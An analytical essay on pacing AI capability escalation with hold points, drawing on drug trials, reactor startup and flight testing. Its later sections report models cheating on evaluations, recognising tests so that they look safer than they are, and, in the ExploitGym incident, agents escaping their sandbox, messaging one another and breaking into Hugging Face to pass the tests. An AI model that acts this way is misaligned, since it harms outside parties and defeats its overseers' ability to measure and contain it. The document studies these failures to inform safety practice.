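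But smaller steps may each need less testing. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had concluded from its GPT-5 tests that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create certain serious risks, including automated AI research. METR could then assess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly by checking that the model was a small improvement in line with the trend. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the AI systems that companies use internally, in an exercise designed to be repeated periodically rather than for every release.

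Some automated tests are cheap. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that running Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, cost $197 on GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1. The hardest level of GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, cost $1,265 on GPT-4.5.

Longer tasks cost much more. *AutoformBench* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, recorded spending of $125,606 on nine models, or about $14,000 each. Unsuccessful attempts accounted for 62% of the total, and more than half went on tasks that at most one model solved. If tests for dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, they will be most expensive while models still fail most of them, which is when evaluators hope for an early warning.

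Building a harder test can cost more than running it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said information about a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000.

Even an expensive test may not give a clear answer. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating by the model. Testing more often would repeat this problem and could leave less time to solve it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six.

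If training stops during the evaluation, idle computers may cost far more than the test itself. If they cost $1 million a day and the developer has no other use for them, a four-week hold would cost $28 million.

### A simple trade-off

The following model illustrates how the cost of holds and the harm from overshoot could determine a step size. Its numbers are invented, so its results are not findings about any of the four fields.

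Let *R* be the natural logarithm of the total rise up to the limit, and *s* the logarithm of each step's ratio. The testers need about *R*/*s* holds, each costing *c*. Suppose they discover the limit only at the first check beyond it. If the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere within a step, the average overshoot is *s*/2. With harm *h* per unit of log overshoot, the total cost is

*cR*/*s* + *hs*/2.

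Smaller steps increase the first term and reduce the second. The total is lowest when

*s* = √(2*cR*/*h*).

For a tenfold rise, *R* is about 2.3. Let each hold cost 1 unit.

| Harm *h* | Best step ratio | Approximate number of holds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1.5 | 6 | 11 |
| 2,800 | 1.04 | 57 | 113 |

The best log step is inversely proportional to the square root of the harm, so when harm is 100 times greater, the step is only ten times smaller. Even so, 57 holds of four weeks each would take more than four years.

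The exact step often makes little difference. Doubling or halving the best log step raises the total cost by only 25%. With *h* at 28, any ratio from about 1.22 to 2.25 keeps the total cost within 25% of its minimum, so the choice between 33% and 40% steps matters little in this model.

In this model, a 4x step is the best choice only if *h* is about 2.4, so that overshooting by a factor of 2.7 is no worse than two or three holds. Anthropic's policy relied on a buffer to prevent overshoot, and the model doesn't include one, so this result doesn't show that Anthropic valued safety so little.

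### When one overshoot is irreversible

The formula assumes that halving the overshoot halves the harm. This is wrong if flutter destroys the aircraft, because the aircraft is lost whether it exceeds the flutter speed by 1 knot or by 20.

Suppose instead that any overshoot causes the same loss *H*. If testers can find the limit only by crossing it, the total cost is *cR*/*s* + *H*. Smaller steps then add holds without preventing the loss, so the formula gives the absurd result that the largest possible step is best. To avoid the loss, testers need a warning before the limit. The largest safe step then depends on the buffer between the warning and the limit, not on the average loss from overshoot.

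Making *h* extremely large doesn't solve this, because the formula still assumes that testers cross the limit. As *h* grows, the recommended step shrinks towards zero and the number of holds grows without end.

It also averages over many escalations. A company that runs dozens of drug trials can compare the average harm with the time saved, but a team whose only prototype breaks up can't recover the loss through quicker tests later.

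Dancey and colleagues recommend smaller dose increases when animal tests suggest severe, irreversible or potentially fatal organ damage, particularly if the toxicity curve is steep.

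## When a small step protects and when it does not

A small step protects only if testers learn something at each hold that makes the next step safer. For that, five things have to be true:

1. The escalation variable tracks the danger.
2. The danger rises no faster than a known rate.
3. Trouble appears before the next step.
4. The test at the hold detects it.
5. The testers can stop or go back without causing harm.

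If one of these is false, halving the step can double the number of holds without preventing any harm.

### The variable and the danger

No escalation variable tracks danger perfectly, but doctors and engineers know where theirs track it poorly. They can compensate by measuring a second quantity, such as drug levels in the blood, heat output per metre of fuel rod or dynamic pressure.

AI developers are less sure what to measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for tracking each model's test loss after pre-training. The OpenAI figures he published put loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Once it fell below 0.8, OpenAI saw what he calls transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics.

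However, Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, in the same figures, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning models, so a test schedule based on loss alone would have missed it.

Pachocki thinks prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly draw out latent abilities that the pretrained model already has. If so, loss would indicate the extent of those abilities, but evaluators would still have to find them. According to Mint's *Explained*, he accepts that loss does not reflect the gains from reasoning.

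He therefore proposes common limits based on loss and other measurements. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, developers would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. The limits would be hold points for the whole industry, and the steps between them would be measured in loss.

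Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He and Pachocki both want shared measures, and neither treats loss as sufficient.

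Losses are also hard to compare between developers. Microsoft could report a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's scale because it had access to OpenAI's test data and splits text into tokens in the same way. Most other developers lack that access and split text differently.

### A rule for the largest safe step

Research on safe exploration gives a formula for step size. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Sui, Gotovos and colleagues present SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best setting of a machine or treatment while trying only settings it can show to be safe. They tested it on simulated data, film recommendations and the choice of electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries.

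Each setting *x* has an unknown score *f*(*x*), which must not fall below a threshold *h*. The algorithm needs at least one setting that is known to be safe. It also needs a number *L*, the steepest rate at which the score can change between one setting and another. Mathematicians call *L* a Lipschitz constant. Because measurements are noisy, the algorithm works with a cautious lower estimate of the score, ℓ(*x*). A new setting *x*′ at distance *d* from *x* counts as safe if

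ℓ(*x*) − *Ld* ≥ *h*.

Suppose the measured score is above the threshold by a margin *m*, and the measurement could be wrong by up to *e*. The formula then gives

largest safe step = (*m* − *e*)/*L*.

For an AI developer, *f* could be a safety score that falls as a model becomes more dangerous, and distance could be measured in doublings of effective compute.

| Measured margin | Measurement error | Steepest fall per doubling | Largest safe step |
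|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 2 doublings, or 4x |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 1 doubling, or 2x |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 1 doubling, or 2x |
| 10 | 4 | 8 | 0.75 doublings, or about 1.7x |

A less accurate test can shorten the step as much as a steeper slope does. In the third row, raising the error from 4 to 12 has the same effect as doubling the slope.

The steps also shrink as the margin is used up. Suppose the margin is 20, the measurement error is 4, and the testers allow for a fall of 8 per doubling when the true fall is 4. The steps are then 4x, 2x, 1.4x, 1.2x and so on, and the total rise approaches 16x but never passes it, although the limit is at 32x. The testers stop one doubling short because, with an error of 4, they could be at the limit without knowing it. Sui and colleagues show that no method with the same information and measurement error could establish that settings beyond such a point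 are safe.

Under the half-distance rule, TU Dresden's students move half the predicted distance to criticality. This is safe if the curve ahead is at most twice as steep as the line through the last two readings and those readings are exact.

SafeOpt's protection depends on *L*, which the algorithm does not estimate. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that the constant is assumed to be known, and that some popular versions of the algorithm leave it out. According to *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), an accurate estimate may be hard to get in real applications. The versions without *L* accept a setting if a statistical model's lower estimate of the score is above the threshold. They then depend on the model being right about how smooth the score is, much as model-based drug trials depend on the assumed shape of the toxicity curve.

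Setting *L* very high to be safe can make the steps too small to be practical. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes the worst-case constant as typically very large and "prohibitive for expansion". With a margin of 20, an error of 4 and a slope of 160 per doubling, the largest safe step is a 7% increase. A tenfold increase would take 34 steps even if the margin never shrank.

The older fields have some basis for estimating the slope. Reactor designers calculate it, and doctors infer it from results in animals and earlier patients. Flight-test engineers combine calculation with measured damping, though these methods can fail to predict flutter that begins abruptly.

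### The debate on sudden abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether the abilities of AI models have such a maximum slope. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. According to the paper, simply extrapolating the performance of smaller models can't predict such an ability. If so, a developer could see no change over several steps and then a large one.

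Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from how researchers score the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that all-or-nothing scores, such as exact match, jump while underlying quantities, such as the probability of each token, change smoothly.

Suppose a model must get all ten parts of a task right, and its success rate on each part rises by 20 percentage points each time compute doubles.

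| Success on each part | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |

If the limit is a 20% success rate on the whole task, the second doubling passes it. A tester who scores only the whole task sees a rise of 2.7 points after the first doubling and, taking that as the steepest possible rise, calculates that the limit is more than six doublings away. A tester who scores the parts separately can work out that 20% on the whole task corresponds to about 85% on each part, which is only 0.75 doublings away.

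The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues therefore helps testers who can find a smoothly changing quantity behind a dangerous ability, but the ability can still appear just as suddenly. A cyberattack that needs ten successful stages does not do its intended damage until all ten work, so an all-or-nothing score may be the right measure of harm.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that the scoring method did not explain every emergent ability. On some tasks, abilities appeared only once pre-training loss fell below a threshold, even when the researchers used a continuous score. Models with the same loss also performed equally well on various tasks whatever their size, provided they shared the same training text, tokenisation and architecture. A developer could therefore use loss to decide which models to treat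 alike, but could not find the next threshold by testing models with higher losses. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), still described such abilities as difficult to predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

### Forecasting since 2025

Recent work has made some forecasts possible under controlled conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites Krajewski and colleagues, who found in 2025 that accuracy on tasks often follows a simple power law in training compute when other conditions are held fixed. It also cites evidence that post-training produces large differences between models trained with similar compute. The paper itself estimates the upper boundary of model performance for a given amount of compute. For a safety rule, this boundary is more useful than an average because the most capable model determines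 the risk.

Whether a model gains an ability also depends partly on chance. Training starts from random parameter values, and Zhao and colleagues found in 2026 that models of the same size may either solve a task reliably or fail it completely depending on those values. Larger models succeed more often. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed this up with ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared suddenly and at random times, when a model learned a task's key attention patterns, meaning which earlier parts of the text to use.

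If this carries over to the largest models, the slope rule needs a different kind of score. Suppose 10% of runs at one level of compute acquire a dangerous ability, and 60% do so when compute is doubled. The probability of acquiring the ability has a slope, but a single run shows only whether that model has it. A clean result from one run is therefore weak evidence about the next, even at the same level of compute, and a developer can rarely afford to repeat its largest run ten times.

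*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) addresses this problem most directly. Howe trained 30 small models with identical settings and tried to forecast when each would acquire induction, the ability to continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. A simpler internal mechanism, which attends to the previous token, forms first. Its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977). The median warning was 975 training steps, about 15% of the run.

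That gives testers a buffer based on measurement. They would need to check for the early mechanism more often than every 15% of training, and more often still to cover the half of the models that gave less warning than the median. But in a second experiment, Howe blocked the ability while leaving the early mechanism useful for another purpose, and the simple alarm went off falsely in all ten runs. A stricter combination of signs gave no false alarms.

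Howe limits his claim to small models and to abilities whose internal precursors researchers already know. Nobody has published a comparable precursor for an ability such as autonomous hacking in a frontier model. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

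He also expects the slope to steepen as models approach the floor on loss, whose level nobody knows, so that smaller improvements in loss correspond to larger gains in ability. A developer that took its value of *L* from earlier models would then underestimate it when the error matters most.

### A steady index and a jumping benchmark

The evidence from 2026 can support either side. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the earlier trend. But on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the best score was 0.5% when it launched in March 2026, and by September Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

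These results can both be true, because an average over many tests can rise smoothly while one ability improves suddenly. The index has also become less steady. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, above the trend before Astra. The index rose seven points from Astra to Fable 5.2 in two months, which would have taken about five months at 16 points a year.

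We can't calculate a slope per unit of compute from either series, because both record scores over time and the developers have not published the models' effective compute. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores also belong to models from different companies, which used different methods. The score rose by about 31 points per doubling if Astra had four times the effective compute of the March model, and by about 16 points if it had 16 times as much. If we treat the score as a measure of danger, purely for illustration, a margin of 20 points and an error of 4 would allow a step in effective compute of 1.4x in the first case and 2x in the second.

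The score also changes a great deal even when training compute stays the same. Astra scored 17.5% on the standard test at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. It reached 99.9% with software that let it keep its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

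### Trouble that takes time to appear

Late toxicity can show up after a cancer trial has moved to a higher dose, and some reactor equipment fails only once it is fully hot. Flight testers have an easier task here, because a vibration grows or dies away within seconds.

With AI, the delay depends partly on how long the model works. In July 2026 OpenAI let some staff use a model trained for long tasks, and they encountered new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A one-hour test cannot show what such a model does on the second day.

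OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access. Limiting access at first resembles giving a new dose to one volunteer before the rest of the group. It works if the first users run into the same problems that later users would, and if the developer waits for those problems to appear.

Waiting to observe the effects of each step becomes harder as progress speeds up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the first rate and less than five months at the second. A six-month observation period would therefore have taken up a small part of the time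 needed for that drop at the earlier rate, but would outlast the entire drop at the current one.

The change may be less dramatic than it looks. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, so the figures do not show that ability now rises faster per unit of compute.

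### Tests that a model can recognise

An AI model can sometimes recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, whereas a wing vibrates the same way whether or not anyone is recording it. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating or training them.

If a model does better on safety tests because it recognises them, every test can be wrong in the same direction. A small drug trial can also mislead, but by chance. Three patients may all happen to escape a common side effect, but the next three probably won't.

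Suppose a test makes the margin look 10 points larger than it is, so the testers read 20 when the true margin is 10. They allow 4 points for error and 8 for each doubling, so the rule permits two doublings, which can take the model 6 points past the limit. Testing again after the first doubling would not help. The true margin could then be 2, but the testers would read 12, and the rule would permit another doubling.

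Evaluators have partial remedies. To measure ability, they can fine-tune the model on the task so that it is more likely to do its best. To learn what it tends to do, they can read its written reasoning as it works, or watch it in ordinary use. But Pachocki also expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to get worse as models improve. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about ability, reporting that the skills relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In the slope rule, *e* is then growing while *m* shrinks, and both changes call for smaller steps.

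### A test that caused harm

People in all four fields accept some danger from testing. Patients in phase I trials suffer side effects, and flutter tests have destroyed aircraft. In July 2026, OpenAI's tests harmed a company that had no part in them.

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. It had meant to cut the AI agents off from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents stuck on their exercises found flaws in a shared software service. They used the service to reach the internet and leave each other messages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for a way to pass the evaluation.

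In an independent investigation, METR found that about 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

A smaller step in compute would probably not have prevented this. OpenAI describes the research model mainly responsible as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a rule based on compute might not have distinguished between them. The agents' persistence mattered more. The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

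The trouble did appear early:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for others |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents brings down the shared service |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
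| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluations |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the June alert to agents using the message board, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. One of OpenAI's teams had already noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant these signs were. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing without understanding what had gone wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure would have required a reactor operator to resolve every anomaly before leaving the 25% hold.

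OpenAI's main reply is that better supervision would have worked. It already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning but was not running it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

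The company also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. Testing under those conditions is safer, but it shows how the protected product behaves, and the evaluators wanted to know what the model could do without protection. To find that out safely, they need containment strong enough for abilities they have not yet measured. Reactor operators face a milder version of this problem when they check that the fuel would survive at the shutdown setting, which is above the next planned power level.

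OpenAI could stop, but doing so disrupted its research. It quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from raising security in its research environments. A reactor operator can lower the power again, but OpenAI could not fully undo what had happened, because agents had already copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset by the time it stopped the evaluations.
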